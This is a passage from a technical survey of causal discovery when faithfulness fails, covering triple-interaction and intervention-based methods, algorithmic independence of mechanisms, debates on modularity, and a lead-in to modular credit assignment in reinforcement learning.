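In *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, Marx, Gretton and Mooij propose 2-adjacency faithfulness, which lets evidence from three variables support an arrow. As usual, an arrow between X and Z is supported if the two are dependent given every set of other variables. If they aren't, there must be a third variable, Y, such that each pair among the three is dependent given the remaining one together with any set of other variables. Y must be a parent or child of X, or another parent of one of X's children, and neither Y nor Z may pass the usual test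 with X. Every arrow must be supported in one of these two ways, whichever end is taken as X. The coin example meets this requirement, so both arrows to Z can stay.

Marx and colleagues proved that three variables with this kind of dependence must include a collider, but the data don't show which one it is. With fair coins, each variable is a noisy exclusive-or of the other two, so these graphs fit equally well:

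- X → Z ← Y
- X → Y ← Z
- Y → X ← Z

A fully connected graph would also pass, but adding SGS-minimality rules it out. Frugality leaves the same three colliders, since each has two edges and no graph with fewer edges fits. Each collider is missing a different edge, so the three belong to different equivalence classes. Combining their edges in one graph gives a triangle, which is not one of the candidates.

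More information can identify the correct graph. If the researcher knows that both tosses came before Z, only the first graph remains. A fourth variable can also help. In an example from Marx and colleagues, the coins affect Z only when a variable W is 1. W and Z are dependent, but W is independent of each coin, even given Z. W and X become dependent only given both Z and Y, which identifies Z as the collider. If W instead affected one of the coins, its dependence on that coin would not reveal which variable is the collider.

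The parity of three fair coins would violate 2-adjacency faithfulness, because any two of the coins together give no information about it. Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, extend this example to parity relations among k + 2 variables, though they suspect that such relations may be uncommon in nature.

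In *Structure Learning for Unfaithful Distributions*, Ramazi and Kalantari (2026) define a minimal dependence set for a target as a set of variables that are each independent of the target on their own but dependent on it given the rest of the set, where no smaller subset shows the same pattern. The two coins form such a set for Z. Under their assumptions, the dependent members of a set connect to the target directly or through colliders. Their algorithm, MD-PC, looks for these sets and returns a class of candidate graphs. Unlike 2-adjacency faithfulness, their definition allows sets of more than two variables.

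### Keeping the links in practice

In *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness*, Hourican and Quax (2026) tested what it takes to recover such links from samples. They added a variable W that copies Z with some errors. Their learner can delete a link either when it discards candidate neighbours of each variable or when it later prunes the assembled graph.

Both stages removed the correct links. X and Z look independent given W, so the first stage discarded X as a neighbour of Z. Hourican and Quax changed this stage to add another candidate to the conditioning set before accepting a deletion. Adding Y restored the dependence, so the stage kept X. But the second stage then tested X and Z without conditioning on anything, found them independent and deleted the link.

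To prevent this, they protected links with a strong joint effect, measured by

J = I(X, Y; Z) − I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one side reveals about the other. J is the information that X and Y together give about Z, minus what each gives alone. The second stage had to keep both links to Z if J exceeded 0.3 bits. In one of their samples J was about 0.7 bits.

They ran all four combinations on 20 samples of 10,000 observations each:

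| First stage changed | Second stage changed | Samples with both links to Z |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 of 20 |
| Yes | No | 0 of 20 |
| No | Yes | 0 of 20 |
| Yes | Yes | 20 of 20 |

Anyone who tested either change alone would have concluded that it was useless. The successful combination also produced about one more false edge per sample than changing only the first stage did. One such edge connected the two coins, because each coin, taken jointly with another variable, is also informative about the other coin.

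The 0.3-bit threshold also limits the method. When noise flipped Z a quarter of the time, J fell below 0.3 and protection made no difference. In another system, with biased coins and uneven errors, protection recovered no additional true links but added a false edge in almost every sample.

A learner that settles on one set of edges has to give up two of the three candidate graphs, even if it keeps both correct links. Hourican and Quax therefore wrote a second program that returns a family of graphs. For each possible order of the variables, it joins an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given everything else that comes before the later one. In the coin example, whichever variable comes last becomes the collider, so the six orders produce the three graphs. The program then drops any graph that violates 2-adjacency faithfulness or SGS-minimality.

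With 10% noise and 10,000 observations, the program returned all three graphs in 42 of 50 samples. With 45% noise, it still did so in 48 of 50, although the protected learner almost never found a link. With 49% noise, it did so in only 12 of 50, and most of the answers wrongly excluded some edge, so returning a family of graphs can seem cautious and still omit the true graph.

### The price of caution

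How much longer the search takes under weaker assumptions depends on whether the tests are reliable. *SAT-Based Causal Discovery under Weaker Assumptions* (Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) encoded several such assumptions for a general-purpose logic solver, which looks for every graph compatible with the test results. With perfect tests on ten variables, the typical solving time was 28 seconds under either faithfulness or adjacency-faithfulness, 52 seconds under triangle-faithfulness with SGS-minimality, and 234 seconds under frugality.

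When the tests were run on samples of 500 observations of six variables, a graph could fit all the results under faithfulness in only 5% of 12,000 runs, compared with 44% under adjacency-faithfulness and 66% under triangle-faithfulness with SGS-minimality. When no graph fits, the solver has to decide which results to disregard, and that takes time. On ten variables, none of the faithfulness-based versions finished any of 100 datasets within an hour, while one based on adjacency-faithfulness finished 95. However, the most accurate version overall on six variables used faithfulness and weighted each test result by how probable it was.

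Weakening the assumption can save computation, but searching for joint effects is harder. Hourican and Quax's family program finished every search with up to eight variables, but the number that produced a graph fell from 188 of 200 with four variables to 51 of 200 with eight. None of the 400 searches with 12 or 20 variables had finished when Hourican and Quax stopped the experiment. They had set no common time limit, so this doesn't show that the searches were impossible. But in one 20-variable setting, the program had used an average of about 20 minutes of processor time per dataset without finishing.

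Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions*, handled hundreds of variables by restricting themselves to linear models with normal noise. Their method first finds a set of possible edges that should include all the real ones, which requires an assumption weaker than triangle-faithfulness. It then searches small neighbourhoods for the graph with the best score. To identify the right equivalence class, they assume that the graphs with the fewest edges all belong to one class. That assumption fails for the two coins, and a linear model with normal noise can't represent an exclusive-or anyway.

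Methods with weaker assumptions can also be less accurate on ordinary data, even if they lose nothing in theory. On a faithful four-variable chain with 10,000 observations, PC returned the right class in 49 of 50 samples, while the family program returned all the right graphs in 42. One mistaken finding of independence can remove a correct graph.

Hourican and Quax also ran four-variable comparisons with their own implementation of MD-PC, but they warn against comparing the sizes of the two methods' answers because the methods make different assumptions. It is also unclear how often real data contain the joint effects that either method looks for. In a recording of 18 units from cultured brain cells, no pair of candidates passed the 0.3-bit threshold, and all four versions of the learner returned the same edges. Hourican and Quax have no rule for telling from a new dataset whether protection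 would be worth the false edges.

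## The case for interventions first

The weaker assumptions discussed so far all rely on observational data. None of them can recover the cancelling triangle, because a collider generates the same data. An experiment can distinguish the two, but researchers usually experiment too late for this to help. They first use independence tests to decide which variables are linked, then experiment to find the direction of the remaining links, so they don't check for a real arrow that the tests removed.

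Mazaheri and colleagues want to reverse the order, using experiments first to establish which links exist and independence tests later as an optional refinement. The experiments would be hard interventions, such as gene knockouts, which set a variable from outside and cut it off from its usual causes.

### The buffered gene

In their main example, gene A affects the expression of gene C directly and also through gene B. B compensates for A, so the two effects cancel, and suppressing A leaves C unchanged. This is the cancelling triangle again, with A, B and C in place of X1, X2 and X3.

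Suppose a researcher sets B from outside and holds it fixed. B no longer responds to A, so only A's direct effect on C remains, and raising A by one unit lowers C by 0.4.

Conditioning on B in observational data is less informative. A and C are correlated given B, but they would also be correlated given B in the collider. Setting B doesn't create this kind of correlation, because a value the researcher chose carries no information about B's usual causes.

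The table shows which other variables respond to each experiment.

| Experiment | Cancelling triangle | Collider A → B ← C | Chain A → B → C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | B | B | B and C |
| Change B | C | None | C |
| Change C | None | B | None |
| Fix B, then change A | C | None | None |

The last experiment comes close to directly testing the definition of an arrow from A to C. Geneticists already do something similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a group of genes that produces a trait, and a second group that takes over if the first is inactive. To find out whether the first group affects the trait, a geneticist can keep the second inactive and vary the first.

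### Most immediate children

B is a most immediate child of A if there is an arrow from A to B and no other directed path from A to B. In the gene example, B is a most immediate child of A, but C isn't, because A also reaches C through B.

Every variable that affects anything has at least one most immediate child. The first of its direct effects in the causal order is always one, because any second path to it would have to pass through an earlier direct effect, and there isn't one.

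Fixing a variable removes it from the graph, which can create new most immediate children. Once the researcher fixes B, the direct arrow is the only path left between A and C, so C becomes a most immediate child of A.

Intervention-immediacy faithfulness requires that, whichever variables the researcher fixes, intervening on A changes the distribution of every variable that is then a most immediate child of A. (The formal definition also covers interventions on several variables at once, but the algorithms don't need that part.) The assumption allows effects along different paths to cancel, because it only concerns pairs with a single path between them.

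Mazaheri and colleagues also assume that an intervention changes only its target and the target's descendants. This assumption follows from the structure of a causal model, much as the Markov condition does.

### The algorithm

Their first algorithm is for researchers who can set any number of variables at once. It has two steps:

1. Change each variable on its own and draw an arrow from it to everything that responds. Then add an arrow from each variable to everything it can reach along the arrows drawn so far.
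2. Go through the variables in causal order and check each arrow. To check X → Y, fix every other variable that still has an arrow into Y, then change X. If Y doesn't respond, delete the arrow.

In the gene example, A changes B, and B changes C. The first step draws A → B and B → C, then adds A → C because A can reach C through B, even though C has not yet responded to A in any experiment. In the second step, the researcher fixes B and changes A, and C responds, so the algorithm keeps A → C. For an ordinary chain, the first step would draw the same three arrows, but C would not respond in the second, so the algorithm would delete A → C.

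Under the two assumptions, the first step finds every pair in which one variable affects the other, directly or indirectly, and the second leaves exactly the true graph. With ten variables, this takes ten single-variable experiments and at most 45 checks. But a check may require setting up to nine variables at once, which is often unrealistic.

### When only k variables can be set at once

The second algorithm needs fewer simultaneous interventions. To check X → Y, it fixes only the smallest set of variables that blocks every other directed path from X to Y. X counts towards the limit of k simultaneous interventions, so this set must contain fewer than k variables. Otherwise, the algorithm leaves the arrow unchecked.

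The five-variable graph used earlier to illustrate PC shows what is lost. In it, A causes B, B causes C and D, and C and D both cause E.

| k | Arrows returned | False arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | A → C, A → D, A → E, B → E |
| 2 | 6 | B → E |
| 3 | 5 | None |

B reaches E through both C and D, so checking for a direct arrow B → E requires setting B, C and D at once. In a tree, being able to set two variables at once (k = 2) is always enough. If one variable affects another only through eight separate intermediates, the researcher must be able to set nine variables at once. When k is too small, the output contains extra arrows but is never missing a real one, as long as the experiments detect every response they should.

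Independence tests can then remove some of the extra arrows. The experiments have already established a causal order, so the researcher can test each remaining arrow given all the other variables that come before the one it points to. In the gene example, if no common causes are missing, single-gene experiments and one test of A and C given B are enough to recover the triangle, without setting two genes at once.

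Avoiding independence tests can also require many more experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, showed that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough for N variables if each experiment can randomise any number of them and there are no hidden variables, selection bias or feedback. For 16 variables that is five experiments, or 15 if each randomises only one variable. Mazaheri and colleagues' first algorithm would need 16 single-variable experiments and up to 120 checks. Five or 15 experiments are enough only because the researcher can also use the relationships between variables within each experiment. A researcher who knows only which variables respond to each single-variable experiment can't distinguish a chain from an ordinary triangle.

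### When every descendant must respond

*Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions* (Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou, 2024) introduced another version of faithfulness for experiments, called interventional faithfulness. It requires that intervening on one variable shift the distribution of another by more than a threshold ε if and only if a directed path leads from the first to the second. The buffered gene violates this condition because there is a path from A to C, but C doesn't respond to A.

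They prove that with ε = 0, the condition holds with probability one in linear models whose coefficients come from a continuous distribution. Like the earlier measure-zero argument, this is weak when evolution or an engineer has balanced the coefficients. They also analyse a weaker condition that requires only direct effects to respond. It allows two indirect paths to cancel, but still excludes the buffered gene, where the hidden effect is direct.

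The failure may matter less in practice than it seems. Chevalley and colleagues aim only to recover a causal order, and their method would still get the order right in the gene example, because A changes B and B changes C. The order doesn't show which arrows exist, so they suggest using regression to find them afterwards.

Their method can also be useful when researchers can't intervene on every variable. Suppose a random graph has 30 variables and researchers have a 75% chance of being able to intervene on each one. If intervening on a variable always changes the variables it directly affects, the best-scoring order puts at most 2.5 arrows backwards on average. If the chance is 50%, the bound rises to 15.

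### How much the assumption rules out

To compare their assumption with strong faithfulness, Mazaheri and colleagues consider linear models in which every noise term has variance 1. Their λ-strong version requires that when an intervention shifts the mean of A by δ, the mean of each most immediate child shifts by at least λ times as much. With every other path blocked, the shift is the arrow's coefficient times δ, so the condition holds exactly when every coefficient is at least λ in size. For the triangle, this removes the bands caused by cancellation and leaves only those around a = 0, b = 0 and c = 0.

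If the coefficients are spread evenly between −1 and 1, each has a probability λ of being too small. The share of systems that violate the condition is therefore at most λ times the number of arrows. With ten arrows and λ = 0.01, about 10% of systems violate it, compared with about 90% that violate strong faithfulness in the simulations by Uhler and colleagues.

However, λ is a partial correlation in strong faithfulness, while here it is a response per unit of intervention. Researchers can make a weak response easier to detect by intervening more strongly. In the triangle with c = −0.399, detecting the overall correlation between A and C takes about 13 million observations. But if the researcher fixes B and shifts A by five noise standard deviations, C moves by about two, and ten measurements with the shift and ten without are usually enough to detect that.

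Weak arrows remain a problem. With 25 arrows and λ = 0.1, about 93% of systems contain at least one coefficient that is too small.

### Two sets of simulations

Mazaheri and colleagues tested the second algorithm on 30 random graphs with ten variables and about 25 edges each. They drew 1,000 observations from each system and another 1,000 for each intervention. They compared the algorithm with PC, using interventions only to direct the edges PC found, and with IGSP, which combines observational and experimental data but still relies on observational independence tests. The error count is the number of edges one would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph.

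In the standard setting, the coefficients lay between −1 and 1. When interventions shifted a variable by only one noise standard deviation, all the methods did about equally well. With shifts of five standard deviations, the new algorithm beat both baselines once it could set two variables together. With shifts of ten and no limit on k, its errors fell to about 4.

They also tried a version with k = 2 followed by independence tests, and varied the coefficient range and intervention strength. This version was the best method in most of these conditions, and typically made about half as many errors as either baseline when both signals were strong. PC did better when the signals were weakest.

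The other setting, meant to test cancellation, used coefficients between −0.1 and 0.1. The baselines made about 15 to 19 errors regardless of how strong the interventions were. The new algorithm made about 6 errors with shifts of five standard deviations, and 4 or 5 with shifts of ten.

Weak arrows seem a more likely cause of the baselines' failure than cancellation, the explanation Mazaheri and colleagues give. A path through one intermediate contributes at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which can cancel only a very weak arrow. With 1,000 observations, a correlation must be about 0.09 or larger to have an 80% chance of being detected, so roughly nine in ten of these arrows are too weak to find reliably. Shifting a cause by ten standard deviations turns a coefficient of 0.05 into a response of half a standard deviation, which is easy to detect.

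This result is good evidence that strong experiments can find weak links, but it tells us little about balanced systems, because neither setting was designed to include cancellations like the one in the gene example. The comparison also somewhat favoured the new algorithm, which could add extra experiments when k was at least 2, while the baselines had only the single-variable ones.

### Links that experiments miss

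An arrow can go undetected even when no other path cancels its effect. Nyberg and Korb (2022) point out that networks of discrete variables can be unfaithful along a single path. The earlier exclusive-or example, in which Z depends on whether two fair coins match, violates intervention-immediacy faithfulness. Setting either coin alone leaves the probability of Z at 50%. The algorithm's first step therefore adds no arrows, its second step has none to check, and it returns three unconnected variables, as PC does. Fixing one coin and changing the other would reveal the link, but the algorithm does not do this.

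Hidden common causes can make a link impossible to find with any hard intervention on the observed variables. Eberhardt (2013), in *Direct Cause*, constructs an example in which X affects Y and both affect Z. A hidden variable U affects X and Z, and another, V, affects Y and Z. X affects Z directly only when U and Y are both 1. In those cases, changing X from 0 to 1 has the following effect:

- If V = 1, which happens 40% of the time, the chance that Z = 1 falls from 80% to 65%.
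- If V = 0, it rises from 80% to 90%.

The average effect is 0.4 × (−15) + 0.6 × 10 = 0 percentage points. Eberhardt shows that no hard intervention on X, Y or Z, alone or in combination, can distinguish this model from one without the arrow from X to Z.

A soft intervention, which changes a variable without cutting it off from its causes, can succeed here. If the intervention makes Y slightly more likely to be 1 when X and V are both 1, then V = 1 becomes more common among cases where X and Y are both 1, and the two effects no longer balance. But such an intervention would be hard to design without already knowing about V.

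In the buffered gene example, by contrast, a soft intervention may not help. If a researcher adds a fixed amount to B, B still responds to A, so the cancellation remains. Mazaheri and colleagues say that their approach would need a stronger assumption to work with soft interventions, such as ones that only partly suppress a gene. Combining soft interventions with independence tests can reveal more. For example, a researcher could nudge C at random and test whether the nudge and A are dependent given B and C. They will be dependent if A affects C directly, because C is then a collider between them.

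The algorithms also assume that there are no causal loops, which excludes Kennaway's controller. But experiments would at least show that this assumption is wrong, because setting the controller's output changes the controlled variable and vice versa, which can't happen in a graph without loops.

In much of environmental and social science, the necessary experiments are impossible or unethical, and Mazaheri and colleagues accept that independence tests remain the right tool there. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, add that many variables have no well-defined intervention. They propose using past experiments on similar problems to learn how far a weak observed association limits the size of a causal effect. A hospital with only observational records of a drug could then draw on trials at other hospitals, if those hospitals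 are similar enough.

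## The case for independent mechanisms

A researcher who can't experiment still needs a reason to read an independence as a missing arrow. The measure-zero argument provides one only if the parameters come from a smooth distribution, and it gives no reason to think they do. Some researchers derive faithfulness from the more basic idea that each mechanism arises independently of the others. A mechanism is the function or program that produces one variable from its direct causes. In the cancelling triangle, the mechanism for X2 contains a, the effect of X1 on X2, while the mechanism for X3 contains b and c, the effects of X2 and X1 on X3. If nothing connects these mechanisms, c = −ab is an unexplained coincidence.

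A system has only one copy of each mechanism, so correlation, which needs many samples, can't measure whether two mechanisms are connected. Algorithmic information theory can, at least in principle, because it compares single objects.

### What two strings share

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s and then stops. A string of 1,000 zeros has a very short program. A record of 1,000 coin tosses almost never has a program much shorter than itself, so its complexity is about 1,000 bits. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is

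I(s : t) = K(s) + K(t) − K(s, t),

which is the number of bits one saves by describing them together instead of separately. If it is about zero, the strings are algorithmically independent, and knowing one of them doesn't help to compress the other. Equations of this kind hold only up to a constant, which depends on the programming language but not on the strings.

In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) imagine asking two people to write down 1,000 binary digits and getting the same string from both. If the digits look like coin tosses, each copy has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, and so does the pair. The copies therefore share about 1,000 bits, so the two people must have communicated or copied from the same source. If the string instead begins 1100100100001111110, the match looks just as suspicious until someone recognises π in binary.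 A short program can print those digits, so the copies share very little information, and both people could easily have thought of π on their own.

Whether shared information is suspicious also depends on background knowledge. The genomes of two unrelated people share a huge amount of information because both people are human. Given a typical human genome as background, they share much less, and whatever they still share may be evidence of a more recent common ancestor.

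### From strings to graphs

Janzing and Schölkopf put strings in place of the random variables in a causal graph. Their algorithmic Markov condition requires each string to be algorithmically independent of all the strings it doesn't affect, given the shortest description of its direct causes. They prove that this is equivalent to the rule that d-separation implies algorithmic independence. It is also equivalent to

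K(x₁, …, xₙ) = the sum of K(xⱼ | direct causes of xⱼ),

so the shortest way to describe all the strings is to describe how each one arises from its causes.

The justification for the algorithmic Markov condition resembles Pearl and Verma's for the ordinary one. The condition follows if a short program computes each string from its direct causes and an extra input, and the extra inputs are independent of each other. It also follows if the programs are long, provided they are independent too. Janzing and Schölkopf take this independence as a first principle, so if two strings came from their causes by the same complicated rule, Janzing and Schölkopf would add another causal link to the graph to explain the similarity.

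Algorithmic faithfulness is the converse claim that algorithmically independent strings are d-separated. No similar derivation supports it, so anyone using it must postulate it. It is also easy to violate. Let x and y each be a record of 1,000 coin tosses, and let z have a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match. Changing x changes z, but knowing x doesn't help compress z without y. (A one-time pad hides messages in this way, with y as the key.) This happens for nearly every choice of x and y, so the violations aren't confined to a set of measure zero. Very simple strings can also violate faithfulness. A string of 1,000 zeros is algorithmically independent of every other string, even those with arrows into it.

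### Mechanisms as strings

The same reasoning applies to the mechanisms themselves if one writes each of them down as a string. Lemeire and Dirkx proposed in 2006 that, for the true causal graph, the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of the mechanisms. Janzing and Schölkopf adopt this as a postulate:

K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = the sum of K(P(Xⱼ | direct causes of Xⱼ)).

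This algorithmic independence of mechanisms is static modularity. It concerns a system's mechanisms as they stand, whereas modularity during learning concerns how they change.

An example shows why the postulate is plausible. A source emits values of X, and a machine turns each value into a value of Y. If the distribution of X helps to describe how the machine works, the machine's designer probably knew about the source, or one designer made both. Passing values from the source to the machine wouldn't create this relationship between them.

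The postulate can also settle questions that faithfulness leaves open. Suppose a factory has two cutting machines, X records which machine made a bolt, and Y is the bolt's length. Each machine's bolts vary normally around that machine's own average, with the same spread. In the graph X → Y, the mechanism for X is a fair coin toss, and the mechanism for Y consists of two averages and a spread. The graph Y → X fits the same data, and neither graph implies any independences. But in Y → X, the mechanism for Y is a distribution of lengths with two humps, and the mechanism for X is an S-shaped curve giving the chance that a bolt of a given length came from the second machine. The middle of the curve has to fall exactly halfway between the humps, and its steepness has to match the humps' width and distance apart. The two mechanisms therefore share information, and a researcher can reject Y → X without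 considering X → Y.

*Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (Janzing and Steudel, 2009) uses this kind of argument to defend a method that infers the direction of an arrow between two variables. The argument doesn't work if the variables are jointly normal, because then knowing how X depends on Y doesn't help describe the distribution of Y.

### What cancellation adds to a description

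Janzing and Steudel say that Lemeire and Dirkx used the postulate mainly to justify faithfulness, since a cancellation requires mechanisms that fit each other. Lemeire and Janzing (2013), in *Replacing Causal Faithfulness with Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*, turned the idea into a theorem. Suppose a formula f gives one parameter, θ, in terms of others, and the parameters involved come from at least two mechanisms. The postulate fails if

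K(f) < K(θ | the other parameters of its own mechanism),

again up to a constant. In other words, it fails if the formula takes fewer bits to write down than the parameter.

In the triangle, the formula is c = −ab. Suppose a and b each have 20 random decimal digits (about 66 bits each), and c equals −ab to 20 places.

| What one describes | Bits, roughly |
|---|---|
| The mechanism for X2, which contains a | 66 |
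| The mechanism for X3, which contains b and c | 133 |
| The two mechanisms separately | 199 |
| The two mechanisms together | 133, plus a few for the formula |

Describing the mechanisms together saves about 66 bits, because b and c determine a. The two mechanisms share nearly all the information in a, so the triangle violates the postulate.

With a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and c = −0.4, however, the postulate allows the cancellation. These numbers take only a few bits each, so the saving falls within the constant. Lemeire and Janzing intend this. They replace the smooth prior with Solomonoff's universal prior, under which each extra bit in the shortest description of a parameter setting roughly halves its probability. Round numbers then have a positive probability, and cancellations among them should occur occasionally. The postulate allows the exclusive-or of two fair coins for the same reason,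 as Lemeire (2016) shows in *Conditional Independencies under the Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*. It would be violated only if the coin had a complicated bias and the mechanism for Z happened to match that bias.

Some violations of faithfulness involve only one mechanism, and the postulate allows those too. If Y is an exact function of X in the chain X → Y → Z, knowing X fixes Y, so Y and Z are independent given X even though an arrow joins them. In another of Lemeire's examples, X and Y are independent causes of Z, and changing Y from 0 to 1 multiplies the chance that Z = 1 by 1.5 whatever X is. X and Y are then still independent among cases where Z = 1, although conditioning on a collider normally makes its causes dependent.

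Janzing and Schölkopf credit Lemeire and Dirkx with showing that faithfulness follows from the postulate, but Lemeire's later theorem for discrete variables requires four further conditions. The parameters must be complex, every arrow must be necessary, no variable may be an exact function of the others, and no mechanism may have the proportional form in the last example. Lemeire considers the independence of mechanisms more fundamental than faithfulness and would trust it where the two conflict. That seems reasonable for deterministic relations, where faithfulness fails even though no mechanism has been tuned to another.

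The postulate does little to rule out the near-cancellations that cause trouble in finite samples. If c differs from −ab by 0.01, knowing b and c narrows a to a small interval, but this shortens the description of a by only six or seven bits. A match that close happens by chance in about one in a hundred systems, so it is only weak evidence that the coefficients are connected. It is still close enough to hide the effect of X1 on X3 from most studies.

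### When no graph passes

A researcher who uses the postulate can end up rejecting every graph. Take the triangle with long random values of a and b, with c = −ab, and with noise variances of exactly 1. The triangle fails because both of its mechanisms contain the digits of a. The collider X1 → X2 ← X3 generates the same data, but its parameters include these:

- the variance of X3, which is 1 + b²;
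- the effect of X3 on X2, which is b/(1 + b²);
- the variance of the noise in X2, which is 1/(1 + b²).

The variance of X3 belongs to one mechanism and the other two numbers to another, yet all three depend on b. The collider, which PC would have returned without warning, therefore fails as well, and so does every other graph without loops that fits the data. In such a case, Janzing and Schölkopf recommend looking for a hidden common cause, a biased sample or a causal loop. That advice fits here, because something presumably set c equal to −ab.

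But this depends on the noise variances being simple. If they were also long, unrelated numbers, the collider's parameters would no longer determine one another. Only the triangle's parameters would repeat any digits, so the researcher would wrongly choose the collider.

### Changing one mechanism at a time

An older version of the idea is that one can change any mechanism while the rest stay fixed. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, calls a system modular if this is possible in principle, even if nobody can do it in practice. Modularity is useful for prediction. An engineer who replaces one component can work out what the whole machine will do from that component's new behaviour and the old rules for the others.

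Modularity in Woodward's sense doesn't imply faithfulness. In the cancelling triangle, someone could raise a from 0.5 to 0.6 without changing b or c, so the triangle is modular even though its effects cancel. Static modularity requires more, because it excludes mechanisms that match in detail even if they can be changed separately. Two identical machines from the same engineer aren't statically modular, though a mechanic could adjust either without touching the other.

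Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend the older idea by tying it to manipulation. They argue that the Markov condition is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, so anyone who gives up the condition must also give up that view of causation. Hausman also argues on empirical grounds that the full cause of anything is very complicated, so any two effects probably have some causes they don't share, and one could use those to change each effect separately.

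Nancy Cartwright thinks that many ordinary machines are counterexamples to modularity. *Modularity* (Cartwright 2001) describes a toaster in which a lever pushes the rack open and bolts hold the rack to the lever. As long as the toaster is intact, nothing can move the rack without moving the lever. Cartwright argues that calling the bolts a separate cause of the rack's movement confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the reasons why it works as it does. She adds that if modularity were universal, nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused. She also reports the philosopher Arthur Fine's suggestion that defenders of modularity have taken a condition that would make causes easy to test and turned it into part of what causation means.

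A carburetor is a better example here, because its mechanisms share information. Cartwright, in *Causation*, lists the rules that govern how much fuel reaches the chamber, including rules for the airflow, the air pressure and the fuel leaving a tube. They all depend on the shape of the chamber, so nobody can alter the shape to change one rule without changing others. Engineers design it this way to save space and materials.

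Woodward's general answer to such cases is that if changing one part always changes another, the proposed division into parts is wrong. For the carburetor, this would mean treating the shape of the chamber as a part or variable of its own. Janzing and Schölkopf would similarly add a causal link to explain why two mechanisms are alike, and Weinberger defended faithfulness by adding whatever had coordinated the parameters. Redrawing the model this way is often sensible, but it makes the principle hard to test, because it treats every counterexample as a mistake about where the parts are. It also helps only a researcher who has noticed the mistake. Cartwright concludes only that some causal systems are modular and some aren't. That position is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an independence, because it makes modularity something to check.

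The argument from manipulation to the Markov condition has held up less well than the idea behind it. Cartwright criticised it in 2002, and Hausman and Woodward acknowledged gaps and reconstructed it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). In *From metaphysics to method* (2006), Cartwright replied that the proof was still invalid and that its premise was really about passing a certain kind of test. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) also finds the proof invalid, and its conclusion much weaker than the Markov condition. Reformulating modularity repairs the proof, but perhaps without adding much insight. Even a sound proof would support only the Markov condition and would not rule out cancellations.

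### Using a quantity nobody can compute

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A file compressor gives an upper bound, but mutual information is a difference between complexities, and upper bounds alone can't determine a difference. Janzing and Schölkopf give the example of encryption with a short key, where a long message and its encrypted version share almost all their information. Cryptographers believe that without the key, no efficient method can distinguish the output of some ciphers from random text, so no practical test would find the shared information.

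Steudel, Janzing and Schölkopf (2010), in *Causal Markov condition for submodular information measures*, replace Kolmogorov complexity with computable measures, such as the length of a compressed file. They tried this with the PC algorithm on passages of English text. The Markov condition still holds for these measures, but only if the mechanisms suit the measure. A researcher therefore has to decide what sort of mechanisms to expect before choosing a measure.

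*Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (Bornschein, Chiappa and colleagues, 2021) proposes a practical score that uses prediction instead. It fits a model to the earlier observations and adds up the model's losses in predicting the next ones. On data from a chain A → B → C, the fully connected graphs scored at least 72 bits worse than the true chain. The reversed chain and the fork, which imply the same independences, came closest to it. But the score gives each mechanism its own parameters and makes no reduction when they match. It therefore penalizes unnecessary arrows but doesn't account for the shared information that would reveal a cancellation.

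Even with a way to compute complexity, researchers would have to estimate the mechanisms from data. Janzing and Steudel note that nobody can learn the exact probabilities from a finite sample, and that those probabilities might take infinitely many bits to describe. With 10,000 observations, a researcher might know a coefficient to within about 0.01, which is six or seven bits, and each further bit takes about four times as much data. At that precision, a cancellation that is exact to 20 digits looks the same as an approximate one that arose by chance. The unspecified constant is also a problem, since it could easily be larger than seven bits. For real objects, Janzing and Schölkopf leave it to the researcher to decide how much sharing is too much, as with the significance level of a statistical test.

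The principle of independent mechanisms may be false in regulated systems, because engineers and evolution fit mechanisms to each other. Lemeire and Janzing discuss complex parameters that match across mechanisms, under the name "metamechanisms". A researcher who could detect such a match would at least know that something had produced it. But the gain of Kennaway's controller could be a random 20-digit number unrelated to anything else in the system, and over a long run the controller's output would still be uncorrelated with the variable it controls.

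## A test for modular learning algorithms

Janzing and Schölkopf's postulate applies to a system whose mechanisms are fixed. A learning algorithm keeps changing its own mechanisms, so components that start out independent may not stay independent. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) extends the postulate to systems that learn. It also gives a test that researchers can apply to an algorithm before running it, assuming algorithmic faithfulness.

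Their example is a taqueria where Colette heats the tortillas, Remy adds the meat and Alfredo wraps the burritos. When the meat makes customers ill and they leave angry reviews, Remy should switch to another filling, such as tofu. Colette and Alfredo should carry on as before, because the restaurant still needs their skills for its quesadillas. In a learning algorithm, credit assignment is the step that turns feedback, like these reviews, into changes to each component. Chang and colleagues argue that an algorithm can change one component independently of the rest only if its credit assignment produces independent updates.

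### States, actions and bids

They apply the test to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (say 0.99) for each step of delay. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return if the agent takes that action and then chooses as well as possible.

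In one of their tasks, the agent must get through three rooms. Each room contains one key, and the state records the room and the key. Opening the door that matches the key moves the agent forward, and any other choice leaves it where it is. The correct sequence of doors is A, B, C, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for opening C in the last room and no other reward.

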